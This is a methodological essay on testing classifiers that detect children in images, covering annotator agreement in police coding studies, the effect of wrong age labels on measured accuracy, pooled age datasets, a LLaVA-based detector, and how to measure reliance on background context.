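### Ten pairs of police coders

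Kloess and colleagues measured agreement among five coders who worked separately and did not discuss their decisions. One was a researcher with more than eight years' experience of police work on child sexual abuse, and the other four were police employees who did not assess such images in their current jobs. The coders went through files from one closed case and recorded whether each image was an illegal image of a child. They did not all see the same files, so the researchers calculated agreement for each pair of coders on the images that both had coded.

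| Coders | Images | Overall agreement | Agreement on positive cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,774 | 92% | 42% | 0.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 1,266 | 95% | 60% | 0.73 |
| 1 and 4 | 1,698 | 93% | 47% | 0.61 |
| 1 and 5 | 2,233 | 95% | 53% | 0.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 1,212 | 93% | 41% | 0.55 |
| 2 and 4 | 1,815 | 87% | 31% | 0.39 |
| 2 and 5 | 1,816 | 90% | 30% | 0.41 |
| 3 and 4 | 1,362 | 93% | 42% | 0.56 |
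| 3 and 5 | 1,241 | 95% | 55% | 0.56 |
| 4 and 5 | 1,778 | 93% | 46% | 0.60 |

(The kappa for coders 3 and 5 is probably a misprint, since their other figures imply about 0.68. Kloess and colleagues also write that four pairs reached their cut-off of 0.61, but only three do so in the table.)

The percentages for positive cases are consistent with dividing the number of images that both coders flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. By that definition, coders 1 and 2 would have both flagged about 103 images, and exactly one of them would have flagged another 142 or so. Neither flagged the remaining 1,500 or so, which is why they agreed on 92% of images overall but on fewer than half of those that either had flagged.

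By the same measure, ICCWD's annotators agreed on 1,675 of 1,738 images, or 96%, so the gap between the studies does not come from kappa's correction for chance. For ICCWD's kappa to fall within the police range, its annotators would have had to disagree on roughly 760 to 1,730 images. They may have disagreed on that many at first and settled most of those disagreements through discussion, but nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains without the earlier counts.

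One coder accounts for much of the low agreement, since the four lowest kappas are all from pairs that include coder 2. A test set labelled by coders 1 and 3 would have looked fairly reliable, while one labelled by coders 2 and 4 would not, even with images from the same case. When a dataset has only two annotators, its kappa can depend heavily on who they are.

The police figures also combine agreement about age with agreement about indecency. Each coder gave a single yes or no to whether the person was under 18 and the image was indecent in law. Two coders could agree that a person was 12 and still record different answers because they disagreed about indecency. They could also disagree about whether someone was 17 or 19 and both record "no" because neither thought the image indecent. Agreement about age alone could therefore be higher or lower than the table suggests.

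### Adolescents

After the coding, the four police employees discussed 56 of the images in a focus group. They had most trouble deciding the age of adolescents. Kloess and colleagues classed 17 of the 20 images on which all the coders had agreed as showing children before puberty, compared with only nine of the 36 on which they had disagreed. (Their breakdown of the 36 adds up to 31.)

Age cannot explain all the disagreements. The coders probably did not doubt that the children in those nine images were under 18, so they presumably disagreed about indecency. Also, 22 of the 36 disputed images fell into the least serious legal category, compared with eight of the other 20. The discussion therefore supports the view that adolescents are harder to label, but does not show how much of the disagreement came from images of adolescents.

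In a 2021 study, Kloess and colleagues asked five forensic analysts who assess such material every day to judge age and legal severity separately. Each analyst coded 100 images, chosen from closed cases to cover a range of ages, and the results include 99 of them. Kappa for the severity category was 0.91. For estimated age, the researchers used the *intraclass correlation*, a measure of agreement for numbers on which 1 is perfect. It was 0.63 when agreement meant giving the same age, and 0.73 when the researchers disregarded any analyst's tendency to guess higher or lower than the others. One analyst's estimates averaged 4.1 years and another's 7.7 for the same set, a large difference for such young children.

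Even so, the analysts seem to have agreed about who was under 18. All five gave each of the 99 images a severity category, which only an image of a child can receive. The choice of images probably explains this, since no analyst estimated any child's age at more than 16 and the average estimates were all below eight. An analyst who mistakes a four-year-old for an eight-year-old will still correctly judge the child to be under 18. In interviews, the analysts said they found people aged about 16 to 20 difficult to judge, but the set contained hardly anyone that old.

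### Surroundings and file names

When the coders in the 2017 study could not judge age from the person's appearance alone, they also considered the type of room and the objects in it. Sometimes the file name suggested that the person was young. Some of their age judgements therefore depended partly on context, which complicates any test of whether a classifier relies on the person or on the surroundings.

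Context can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Two coders who believe the same file name will give the same answer even if the name is wrong. Kloess and colleagues suggest that file names may have increased agreement in their study, although the names did seem to match the images. They also suggest that knowing the rest of a suspect's collection may have reduced agreement, because it could change how a coder interpreted a doubtful image.

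The analysts in the 2021 study relied less on surroundings, and some stressed that they had to judge each image on its own. Kloess and colleagues attribute the difference to the analysts' daily experience with the work.

ICCWD's annotators saw each whole image, including the background, but did not use captions. Garcia and colleagues cropped their pictures to keep workers from using context to judge age. Cropping may be one reason for their lower kappa, but the age bands also differed, so it is impossible to say how much it contributed.

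### Different thresholds for "child"

Labellers can disagree even when a person looks the same age to all of them, because they may need different amounts of evidence before they answer "child". One police coder felt that leaving a borderline image unflagged would be a disservice to the person in it, and thought she might have classified such images differently on another day. The forensic analysts, by contrast, said that if they were not sure a person was a child, they left the image out or marked it for others to review, because they might have to defend their decision in court.

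ICCWD's rule, "more likely than not", lies between that of a coder who flags images just in case and that of an analyst who wants to be certain. If all of them thought there was a 70% chance that someone was under 18, ICCWD's annotators and the coder would answer "Child", but the analyst would not. The different answers would count as disagreement in kappa, although everyone's estimate of the person's age was the same.

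Repeated judgements can show whether a labeller's own standard is stable. In *Capturing variability in children's faces*, participants estimated the ages of artificial faces of children, five of them twice. The intraclass correlation was 0.94 between a participant's two estimates and 0.53 between different participants, which suggests that stable personal differences caused much of the disagreement. But the participants estimated ages in years, so the result does not show whether their threshold for answering "child" would stay the same.

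### What an agreement study should report

In a good study of agreement near 18, annotators would label every image independently, and researchers would calculate kappa from those answers before any discussion. The researchers would specify the threshold for "child" and ask about age separately from any legal question. They could still settle disagreements afterwards to produce final labels, as long as they reported how many answers changed.

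They should also report agreement separately for each age band. The next table shows why, using invented results for two annotators and 100 images in each band. Within each band, the two annotators answer "child" the same number of times.

| Age band | Both "child" | Annotators disagree | Both "not a child" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 |
| 15–17 | 58 | 24 | 18 | 76% | 0.43 |
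| 18–20 | 22 | 24 | 54 | 76% | 0.47 |
| 30–32 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 98% | −0.01 |
| All bands | 178 | 52 | 170 | 87% | 0.74 |

The overall kappa of 0.74 is much higher than the values for the two bands next to 18. In the youngest and oldest bands, the annotators almost always agree, but kappa is slightly negative because nearly every answer is the same, which puts chance agreement at about 98%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harms from AI, shows a similar problem in practice. Its kappa is exactly zero for some tasks in which one annotator gave the same answer every time, so it reports percentage agreement and Gwet's AC1, which lopsided answers affect less. People who test child-detection classifiers should likewise report percentage agreement and the counts next to each kappa.

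Researchers have to define the age bands without using the labels they are comparing. If they defined "borderline" images as those on which the two annotators disagreed, agreement on borderline images would be zero by definition. Using recorded birth dates or the average guess of a separate panel would avoid this.

Each band needs enough images as well. If two annotators agree on 79% of 300 images with balanced labels, kappa is 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.67. With only 50 images, the interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.81, which is too wide to distinguish poor agreement from good. If 3% of web images were borderline, a random sample would need 10,000 images to include 300 of them, so searching for borderline images deliberately would take less work.

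Researchers should publish each annotator's original answers, as Plank advises. Garcia and colleagues release up to three labels for each person in their dataset and anonymised information about the annotators' ages and backgrounds. With similar records for ICCWD, anyone could calculate the kappa for the answers annotators gave before discussion and find the images on which they first disagreed.

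## What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Two annotators can agree on a label and both be wrong. The test then marks a correct answer as an error. If the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, they make a good classifier look worse than it is. If the classifier tends to make the same mistakes as the annotators, its score goes up, and it can score higher than a more accurate classifier.

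The examples below assume that the classifier is meant to detect people who are actually under 18, but the arithmetic is the same if the target is apparent age.

### Errors unrelated to the classifier's

Suppose that a share *v* of the images labelled "child" really show children, while the rest show only adults. The classifier flags the real children at its true positive rate (TPR) and the adults at its false positive rate (FPR), so

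measured true positive rate = *v* × TPR + (1 − *v*) × FPR

If *v* is 0.9 and the classifier has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the result is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. Even a perfect classifier, which flags every child and no adults, would score only 90%.

The formula assumes *independence*, meaning that among actual adults, and likewise among actual children, the classifier is as likely to flag someone the annotators mislabelled as someone they labelled correctly.

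The false positive rate changes in a similar way. If a share *u* of the images labelled "not a child" really show children, then

measured false positive rate = *u* × TPR + (1 − *u*) × FPR

With *u* = 0.1, the same classifier has a measured false positive rate of 14% instead of 5%. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

measured TPR − measured FPR = (*v* − *u*) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the difference between the two rates shrinks from 90 percentage points to 72. If testers rank classifiers by this difference, independent label errors bring the scores closer together but do not change their order, as long as *v* is greater than *u*.

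A tester who knows *v* and *u* can work backwards to the true rates:

TPR = ((1 − *u*) × measured TPR − (1 − *v*) × measured FPR) ÷ (*v* − *u*)

In the example, this gives (0.774 − 0.014) ÷ 0.8, or 95%. But to estimate *v* and *u*, the tester needs birth dates for at least a sample of the images.

The mix of images can change *v* even when annotators are equally careful. Suppose they label every child correctly but mislabel 2% of adults as children. With 1,000 children and 1,000 adults, *v* is 98% and the classifier scores 93%. If there are 9,000 adults instead, the annotators mislabel 180 of them, *v* falls to 85% and the same classifier scores 81%.

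### Errors that annotators and classifiers share

Independence is unlikely in practice, because annotators and classifiers judge the same pixels. A 17-year-old who looks 25 will probably mislead both.

The next table shows how much this matters for an invented test set of 1,000 children and 1,000 adults. The annotators mislabel 100 of each, so *v* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.1.

| Classifier | True TPR | True FPR | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
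|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, errors independent of the annotators' | 95% | 5% | 86% | 14% |
| B, some errors in common | 95% | 5% | 92% | 8% |
| C, exactly the annotators' errors | 90% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

A and B are equally accurate, but B scores better because it flags 40 of the 100 adults the annotators mistook for children, while A flags five. C is the least accurate of the three but gets a perfect score. More images would not expose the problem if the same annotators labelled them.

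A real comparison shows a similar reversal. Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues (2025), in *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors*, trained an age-estimation model on six collections of faces, then trained it again without CACD2000, a set of celebrity photographs with unreliable ages. Leaving CACD2000 out reduced the average error on all six other test collections, for example from 4.17 to 3.37 years on CLAP2016, but raised it from 4.39 to 6.28 years on CACD2000's own test images. Testing only on CACD2000 would therefore have favoured the model that was less accurate on the other six.

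Shared label errors may not fully explain the result, since a model trained on CACD2000 has also learned what that dataset's pictures look like. In *Unraveling the Age Estimation Puzzle*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) compared several ways of training age estimation models and found that, whichever one they used, the models did worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

### A few wrong labels near 18

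Most labelling mistakes involve people close to 18. If 3% of the images in a test set of 10,000 are borderline and 30% of those have the wrong label, the set contains 90 wrong labels, or only 0.9% of the total. A tester who checked 200 images at random would expect to find about two.

The same 90 errors greatly distort the results on the borderline images. If half of the 300 images show children and the annotators err equally often in both directions, *v* is 0.7 and *u* is 0.3. Suppose one classifier has an actual true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 20% on these images, and another has rates of 70% and 30%. If the classifiers' errors are independent of the labelling errors, their measured true positive rates are 62% and 58%. The difference has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, which is about the standard error of each rate with 150 images labelled "child", so the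 test could easily rank the two classifiers in the wrong order.

An average over all ages can hide large differences near 18 even when the labels are good. Anda, Lillis and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Borderline Adulthood Facial Age Estimation through Ensemble Learning*, used 12,792 pictures of people aged 0 to 25, with equal numbers for each year of age. Amazon's service and DS13K, a program the researchers trained, each put people in the correct one of five age groups about 55% of the time, averaged over the groups. Amazon's service was right 15% of the time for people aged 16 and 17 and 87% of the time for those aged 18 to 25. DS13K was right 68% and 70% of the time for the same two groups.

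### Leaving out the hard images

Testers often drop images on which annotators disagree, as Kireev and colleagues did with ICCWD. This removes some wrong labels, but also images that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Suppose annotators disagree about 100 of 1,000 images of children, and a classifier flags 60% of those and 97% of the rest. Its true positive rate is 93.3% on all the images and 97% without the disputed ones. Labels that both annotators got wrong stay in the test, and a classifier may well make the same mistakes.

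Testers could also leave a gap around the age limit, for example by excluding everyone aged 15 to 20. The oldest minors in the test would then be 14. The programs in NIST's test missed far more 17-year-olds than 14-year-olds, so this gap would hide many of the errors.

Leaving out ages near 18 is easier to justify in training than in testing, because the model would otherwise learn from similar faces with opposite labels. Gaul and colleagues' model has a separate output for each of four age limits. They trained the output for 18 without people aged 15 to 20, but kept those people in the test.

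### The 2025 underage benchmark

Gaul and colleagues assembled 109,089 test images from nine face collections and used 38,924 of them in their main test. They left out two collections that made up 64% of the total. One has small, tightly cropped faces and age labels that seem noisy, and the other has poor webcam and infrared pictures. CACD2000 still supplies 27% of the main test, although Paplhám and Franc report that its creators advise against using it to evaluate age estimation.

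The researchers also searched for wrong labels. They trained a preliminary model and inspected the images where its estimate differed most from the recorded age, such as those labelled as minors but estimated to be at least nine years older. They removed an image only if the recorded age was clearly wrong or the picture did not show a real face, and kept doubtful cases to avoid favouring their own model. They removed 2,777 of 303,075 training images and 114 test images.

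This method can't find a wrong label that matches the model's estimate. If the record gives a 17-year-old's age as 21 and the model also estimates 21, nobody looks at the picture. The label errors that remain after cleaning are more likely to be ones a similar model would repeat.

Gaul and colleagues then set each model's threshold so that it found 99% of the minors in the main test. They compared the models by precision and by F2, a score that combines precision with the true positive rate and gives more weight to the latter:

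F2 = 5 ÷ (1 ÷ precision + 4 ÷ TPR)

A model that only estimated age had a precision of 45% and an F2 of 0.801, compared with 56% and 0.857 for the final model, which had the age gap and the separate outputs. According to the labels, 44 of every 100 people the final model flagged were adults. The age-only model had to flag everyone it placed below 32 to miss only 1% of minors.

Adding the age gap to an otherwise identical model lowered F2 from 0.869 to 0.857 on the main test but raised it from 0.809 to 0.833 on a second test of about 20,000 images with unusual poses, strong expressions or poor image quality.

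A requirement to find 99% of minors is very sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of the images labelled "under 18" show adults, perhaps because of wrong dates. A classifier that separated minors from adults perfectly would flag 98% of the images with that label. To reach 99%, it would also have to flag half of the mislabelled adults. If the mislabelled adults look like other adults, the classifier would have to flag about half of all adults. The threshold of 32 may therefore reflect wrong labels that survived the cleaning as well as the model's own errors.

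### Age bands and pooled datasets

Some collections record only an age band, and bands such as 10–19 and 15–20 straddle 18. If a tester counts everyone in the 10–19 band as a child and ages are spread evenly, *v* is 80%, and a classifier with true rates of 95% and 5% scores 77% on the band. For the 15–20 band, *v* is 50% and the same classifier scores 50%. Leaving such a band out creates a gap around 18, which causes the problems already described.

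*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (Nowak, 2026) describes a prototype that looks for children in camera footage of farms and other workplaces and passes possible cases to human reviewers. Nowak pools fourteen collections with different kinds of labels. They include IMDB-WIKI, whose ages depend on an estimate of when each picture was taken; UTKFace, whose ages came from a program; and FairFace and Adience, which each have an age band that straddles 18. A single average error over this pool combines errors measured against birth records, estimates and age bands.

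On 146,735 images from the pool, the age-estimation part of the system had these average errors:

| Age group | Images | Average error | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 5,504 | 2.3 years | 95% |
| 8–12 | 3,389 | 3.2 years | 84% |
| 13–16 | 5,315 | 5.4 years | 50% |
| 17–18 | 3,501 | 5.8 years | 49% |
| All ages | 146,735 | 4.3 years | Not given |

People aged 13 to 18 make up 6% of the images. Removing them would lower the overall error from 4.27 to 4.19 years, so the overall figure barely reflects the error at those ages. The 17–18 age group also combines minors with adults.

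Part of the error near 18 comes from the system's design. If the first model estimates an age below 20, the system sends the face to a second model trained for ages 0 to 12. It did this for two-thirds of the people aged 13 to 16. Nowak warns against relying on the system alone for any decision at the legal working age.

The labels may also add to the error. On a separate set of 6,165 faces called FairFace-Africa, the system's average error was 7.4 years for the 13–19 group. Nowak counts 2,736 faces aged 16 or under in this set, which is exactly the total for the groups 0–4, 5–12 and 13–19, so nobody in the 13–19 group has a recorded age of 17, 18 or 19. Somebody probably converted FairFace's 10–19 band to a single age of about 15, which would make a 19-year-old count as a child. If the real ages are spread evenly over the band, a program that estimated every age correctly would still have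 an average error of 2.5 years against such labels.

Pooling image collections can also make one kind of picture come mostly from one age group. In Gaul and colleagues' benchmark, under-18 precision was 92% for faces turned far to one side, compared with 56% in the main test. Precision was higher because most of the strongly turned faces come from a collection that contains only children, which left few adults for the model to flag by mistake, and not because turned faces are easier to judge.

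### Labels from another program

One model's age estimates can serve as labels for training or testing another. Nowak used an existing model's estimates to label pictures without ages, then trained a new model with those labels. The existing model had an average error of 3.65 years, and the new one could not get much below that.

When a program produced the labels used in a test, as DEX did for UTKFace, similar programs have an advantage. Anda and colleagues built DS13K by retraining DEX, and their pictures included some from UTKFace. They trained DS13K on 80% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, so it could learn labelling errors that appeared in both parts. Amazon's service didn't have that advantage. This could explain some of DS13K's lead at ages 16 and 17, although a gap as large as 68% to 15% probably has other causes too. One is that Amazon's service tended to overestimate ages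 in that group.

### A detector that finds 99% of children

Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) wanted to remove pictures of children from research datasets. In *Neglected Risks*, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether each picture contained a child, and they report a true positive rate of 99.0%. The best method on ICCWD reached 75.3%, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

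LLaVA's false positive rate was 24.4%, three times that of the best method on ICCWD. Another version of LLaVA in the same study had a false positive rate of 6.2% and found 87.0% of the children.

The images were also easier to label. Caetano and colleagues started with 4,500 Instagram posts whose text contained a keyword related to children, family, school, the beach, work or a few other subjects. From these they hand-picked 701 pictures of identifiable children and 663 pictures without children, some chosen because they might confuse the model. ICCWD's random sample also includes children who are hard to make out.

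The targets also differ, because LLaVA's prompt excluded drawings and children whose faces weren't visible, whereas ICCWD counts both. Caetano and colleagues also used captions and written descriptions to decide whether a teenager was under 18, while ICCWD's annotators could use only the picture.

The 99.0% is the best result from 72 combinations of model version and question, and the researchers developed the questions on the same images. The best combination missed about seven children, and four others missed about eight. The highest of so many scores tends to overstate how well that combination will do on new images.

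The false positive rate in the small test, 24.4%, was higher than in the full dataset from which the test images came. When Caetano and colleagues ran the winning combination on all 272,245 pictures in that dataset, it flagged 15.4% of them. At the small test's rate, it would have flagged at least 24.4%, even if the dataset had contained no children. The pictures without children in the small test must have been unusually difficult to classify.

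They also tried the same combination on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a large public dataset. The true positive rate fell to 71.7% and the false positive rate to 16.2%. Wrong labels explain some of the errors. Many pictures labelled "girl" showed adult women, and some pictures of children were labelled only "man" or "woman". Other mistakes involved teenagers, whom Caetano and colleagues describe as hard for human evaluators too.

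The label-noise formulas show that wrong labels cannot account for the whole change. If LLaVA's actual true and false positive rates had still been 99.0% and 24.4%, and the label errors were independent of LLaVA's errors, a measured true positive rate of 71.7% would require 37% of the "child" labels to be wrong. The measured false positive rate could not have fallen below 24.4%, because children mislabelled as adults can only raise it. The pictures must therefore have differed in difficulty. To find out whether LLaVA detects children better than the methods tested on ICCWD, somebody would have to run them all on the same images, with the same target and at the same false positive rate.

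## Whether reliance on context can be measured

Some of the difference between LLaVA's results on the two collections may come from the settings in which people appeared. A classifier trained mostly on pictures of children in classrooms and playgrounds may learn to respond to those settings as well as to the child. It would then miss more children in offices and flag more adults in playgrounds as children.

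Everything in or around an image except the person's face and body is *context*, including the room, objects, clothing, other people and the caption. A *shortcut* is a cue that tends to accompany the target in the data but is no part of it. To find out whether a classifier uses context as a shortcut, a tester can compare two true positive rates (TPRs):

shortcut gap = TPR in child-typical contexts − TPR in adult-typical contexts

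A classifier that flags 95% of children in playgrounds and 80% of those in offices has a shortcut gap of 15 percentage points. But annotators may also use context, as the police coders studied by Kloess and colleagues did. If they do, the labels are most likely to be wrong in the images the tester needs for the comparison.

### Context under three targets

If the target is chronological age, context is fair evidence. *SPELUNKA* (2026) defines *spurious correlations* as features whose link with the labels is coincidental or the result of confounding. A classroom doesn't fit this definition well, because most of the people in it are there because of their age. A strict reading of "no part of the target" would make even the face a shortcut, since nothing visible in a picture is part of a birth date.

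Using context can lower the error rate when faces are ambiguous. Suppose 200 people have equally youthful faces and half of them are under 18. Children make up 80 of the 100 people in child-typical contexts and 20 of the 100 in adult-typical contexts. A classifier that uses only faces has to give everyone the same answer, so it is wrong about 100 people. A classifier that follows the context is wrong about 40, but it flags every child in the child-typical contexts and none in the others, which gives it a shortcut gap of 100 points.

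A classifier can therefore have a low error rate and a large gap. The gap still matters, because the 20 children the classifier misses are all in settings where people don't expect children. A company that wants to protect those children may prefer a classifier with more errors overall and a smaller gap.

If the target is apparent age judged from the whole image, the observers' estimates partly reflect context. For example, other people in a picture change how old someone looks. In an experiment reported in *Asymmetric contextual effects in age perception*, 68 students estimated the ages of passport faces shown alone or between two other faces. Younger neighbours lowered the estimates by an average of 1.04 years, and older neighbours raised them by 0.44 years.

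*Contextual and own-age effects in age perception* reports a similar effect of younger neighbours, about 0.9 years for observers in their twenties and 0.5 years for those in their sixties. Older neighbours made no significant difference. Observers in that experiment judged only faces of people aged 25 or over, so the size of the effect on teenagers is less certain.

A one-year shift in apparent age is enough to change many labels near the cut-off. If a group's apparent ages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of three years, lowering them all by 1.04 years moves about 14% of the group from "not a child" to "child".

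Relying on context is clearly a shortcut only if the target is the apparent age of the person alone. The next table shows the three targets for a hypothetical 20-year-old photographed among younger friends. Observers would guess 18.5 if they saw only this person and 17.5 if they saw the whole picture. The classifier flags the image.

| Target | Correct label | Result of the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological age | Not a child | False alarm |
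| Apparent age, whole image | Child | Correct |
| Apparent age, person alone | Not a child | False alarm |

ICCWD belongs in the middle row because its annotators judged whole images without captions. The target defined by its labels therefore includes the background but not the caption. By the strict definition, a caption is a shortcut, even though captions helped the detectors that Kireev and colleagues tested find more children.

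### Two classifiers tested on the same labels

Annotators who use context can make the shortcut gap misleading in both directions. Suppose the target is chronological age and a test set has 1,000 people in child-typical contexts and 1,000 in adult-typical ones, and half of each group are children. In child-typical contexts, the annotators label all the children correctly but also label 20% of the adults "child". In adult-typical contexts, they label all the adults correctly but label 20% of the children "adult".

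| People labelled "child" | Child-typical contexts | Adult-typical contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 500 | 400 |
| Adults | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

One classifier ignores context and flags 90% of children and 10% of adults in every setting, so its true gap is zero. In the child-typical contexts, it flags 450 of the 500 children and 10 of the 100 mislabelled adults, for a total of 460 out of 600. In the adult-typical contexts, it flags 360 out of 400.

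Another classifier flags exactly the people the annotators labelled "child", so it finds all 500 children in the child-typical contexts but only 400 of the 500 in the adult-typical ones.

| Classifier | Measured TPR, child-typical | Measured TPR, adult-typical | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores context | 77% | 90% | −13 points | 0 |
| Copies the annotators | 100% | 100% | 0 | +20 points |

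The test measures a gap of −13 points for the classifier that ignores context and no gap for the one that depends on it. False positive rates don't reveal the problem either. The context-dependent classifier copies the annotators, so its measured false positive rate is zero in both contexts, while the classifier that ignores context has a rate of 10% in child-typical contexts and 23% in adult-typical ones.

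All of this assumes that the labels should record something other than the annotators' impressions of the whole image. If those impressions are the target, the labels and the measured gaps are correct. The −13 points would then mean that the first classifier fails to use context as observers do.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) describes the same danger for groups of people. A classifier whose error rates are equal across groups when measured against noisy labels can have unequal error rates when measured against correct labels. The paper proves an exception for groups whose labels are equally noisy.

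Even when annotators are equally careful in both contexts, their labels can still be noisier in one than in the other if the contexts contain different shares of children. Suppose children make up 80% of the people in child-typical contexts and 20% in adult-typical ones, and annotators who ignore context label 5% of adults "child" in both. With 1,000 people in each context, 10 of the 810 "child" labels are wrong in the child-typical contexts and 40 of the 240 in the adult-typical ones. The classifier that ignores context then scores 89% and 77%, a gap of 12 points, although neither it nor the annotators used context.

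Ordinary photographs have this kind of imbalance because child-typical contexts are the ones where more children appear. A tester can avoid the false gap by selecting the same proportion of children for both contexts, but this requires knowing which people are children.

### How far wrong labels can move the gap

If a tester can limit the share of wrong labels, simple algebra limits the error in the gap. Let *e* be the share of "child" labels that are wrong in a context and *r* the measured true positive rate there. Let *t* be the share of correctly labelled children whom the classifier flags, and *f* the share of mislabelled adults whom it flags. The measured rate is a weighted average of *t* and *f*, so

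*t* − *r* = *e*(*t* − *f*)

Both *t* and *f* lie between 0 and 1, so *t* cannot differ from the measured rate by more than *e*. This limit holds even if the classifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the annotators, unlike the label-noise formulas that assume independent errors.

For a given *r*, the highest possible *t* is *r* ÷ (1 − *e*), when the classifier flags none of the mislabelled adults. The lowest is (*r* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*), when it flags all of them. If *e* is the same in both contexts and the measured gap is *G*, the gap among correctly labelled children must lie between

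(*G* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*) and (*G* + *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*)

With *e* = 0.05, a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −5.3 to +5.3 points, and a measured gap of 10 points with a true gap from 5.3 to 15.8. The measured and true gaps cannot differ by more than 2*e*, or 10 points. A measured gap larger than *e* cannot be entirely due to adults mislabelled as children.

The limit leaves out children whom the annotators labelled "adult", because they are not counted in the measured true positive rate. In the example, the classifier that copies the annotators flags all the correctly labelled children in both contexts, so the gap among them is zero. The true gap of 20 points comes entirely from the 100 children with the wrong label.

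Let *m* be the share of children in a context whom the annotators labelled "adult", and *h* the share of those whom the classifier flags. The true positive rate for all children is

TPR = (1 − *m*)*t* + *mh*

If *m* equals *e*, this becomes *r* + *e*(*h* − *f*). The true rate can then be up to *e* above or below the measured rate, and the measured gap can be off by up to 2*e* in either direction. If both are 5%, a measured gap of 8 points could mean a true gap anywhere from −2 to +18 points.

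Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived limits of this kind for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers usually score these tools against arrest records, which miss some people who reoffend, just as annotators label some children "adult". For COMPAS, a widely used tool, Fogliato and colleagues found that reoffending that didn't lead to arrest could make the true difference between racial groups the opposite of the measured one. They add that the extreme cases look unlikely but that the data alone generally can't rule them out.

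When most images show no child, a low error rate in the "adult" labels can mean that annotators missed a larger share of the children. If 1% of ICCWD's 8,262 "NoChild" labels were wrong, the annotators would have missed about 83 images of children, or 4.7% of all such images. A tester who checked only the "child" labels would not find them.

### Changing only the background

A tester can measure a classifier's reliance on context without age labels, by showing it the same person against different backgrounds and counting how often its answer changes. Because the person is the same each time, any change must come from the background or from the editing used to replace it.

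In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment of this kind on gender. They blacked out the people in four image collections and trained a program to predict each person's gender from what was left. With equal numbers of men and women, it was right 58% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based on a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time.

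They then blurred the backgrounds and asked several models questions about each person, such as "Is this person selfish?" Their bias score was the difference between the shares of "yes" answers for men and for women, so it compares two rates, as the shortcut gap does. Weak blurring changed the score by 6% to 175% of its original size, depending on the model and the collection, with a median change of about 20%. In one collection, masking objects moved a model from least biased to second most biased.

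The largest percentages overstate the changes because some of the original scores were small. For example, a difference that grows from one percentage point to 2.75 points has increased by 175%. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measured how stable the scores were, not how accurately the models recognised gender. Still, a shortcut gap of a few points could be just as sensitive to small changes in the pictures.

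Context sometimes has little effect. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers kept the scene the same and inserted a man or a woman. A measure of the gender signal inside the model was close to zero for an empty construction site. Inserting a person shifted it towards that person's gender, and the response was concentrated on the person. The results for a kitchen were similar. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) reports a smaller test, in which adding glasses to pictures of two people did not change whether a program classified either one as young.

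If chronological age is the ground truth, testing a classifier on the same person against two backgrounds can prove that it has made errors. The person has only one age, so if the classifier outputs "child" for one background and "not a child" for the other, one output must be wrong. If the output changes for 80 of 1,000 people, at least 80 of the 2,000 outputs (4%) are wrong, though we can't tell from the test which ones.

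*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) uses the same logic for voices. The researchers asked models whether each speaker was over 13 and, separately, whether the speaker was over 18. In 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers (3.2%), the model answered "no" to 13 and "yes" to 18. Such a pair must contain an error, whatever the speaker's age.

But errors on edited pictures don't establish that a classifier would do better without context. If a tester showed each of the 200 people with equally youthful faces in both kinds of context, the classifier that follows context would be wrong half the time. On the original pictures, where most of the people in child-typical contexts were children, it was wrong only 20% of the time. The edited pictures measure reliance on context in a set where context carries no information about age.

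If the target is apparent age judged from the whole image, the correct label may change with the background. The tester can allow for this by also showing the edited pictures to observers. Suppose a new background raises the share of observers who say "under 18" from 40% to 50%, and the share of pictures the classifier flags from 40% to 65%. Ten points of the classifier's 25-point rise match the observers' rise, and the other 15 show how much more the classifier relies on the background than the observers do.

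### Empty scenes and editing errors

Pictures with nobody in them avoid the question of age, because a classifier that flags an empty playground has raised a false alarm under all three targets. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind with objects. A version of LLaVA reported an object in 56% to 65% of pictures that contained the object's usual surroundings but not the object. After retraining meant to weaken such associations, it did so in 12% to 23%.

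A high rate of false alarms on empty scenes is good evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't measure the shortcut gap. A classifier might flag an empty playground and still classify people in playgrounds mainly by their faces. The same paper acknowledges that context can sometimes help a model recognise an object, so it checks whether the retraining introduces new errors.

Editing a picture to test whether a classifier relies on the background can distort the result. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) identifies two risks of using a generative program to remove something from a picture: the program fills the gap with what it has learned to expect, and it may alter other parts of the picture. In a child-detection test, a small change to the face could make the person look older or younger, and the tester would wrongly attribute the effect to the background. To check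 their findings, the researchers repeated the edits with a different program on 1,306 scenes, and their main results held.

Hirota and colleagues avoided generative editing for this reason and used simple operations such as blurring. They also asked people to confirm that the changes did not affect perceived gender. A child-detection test would need a similar check for perceived age.

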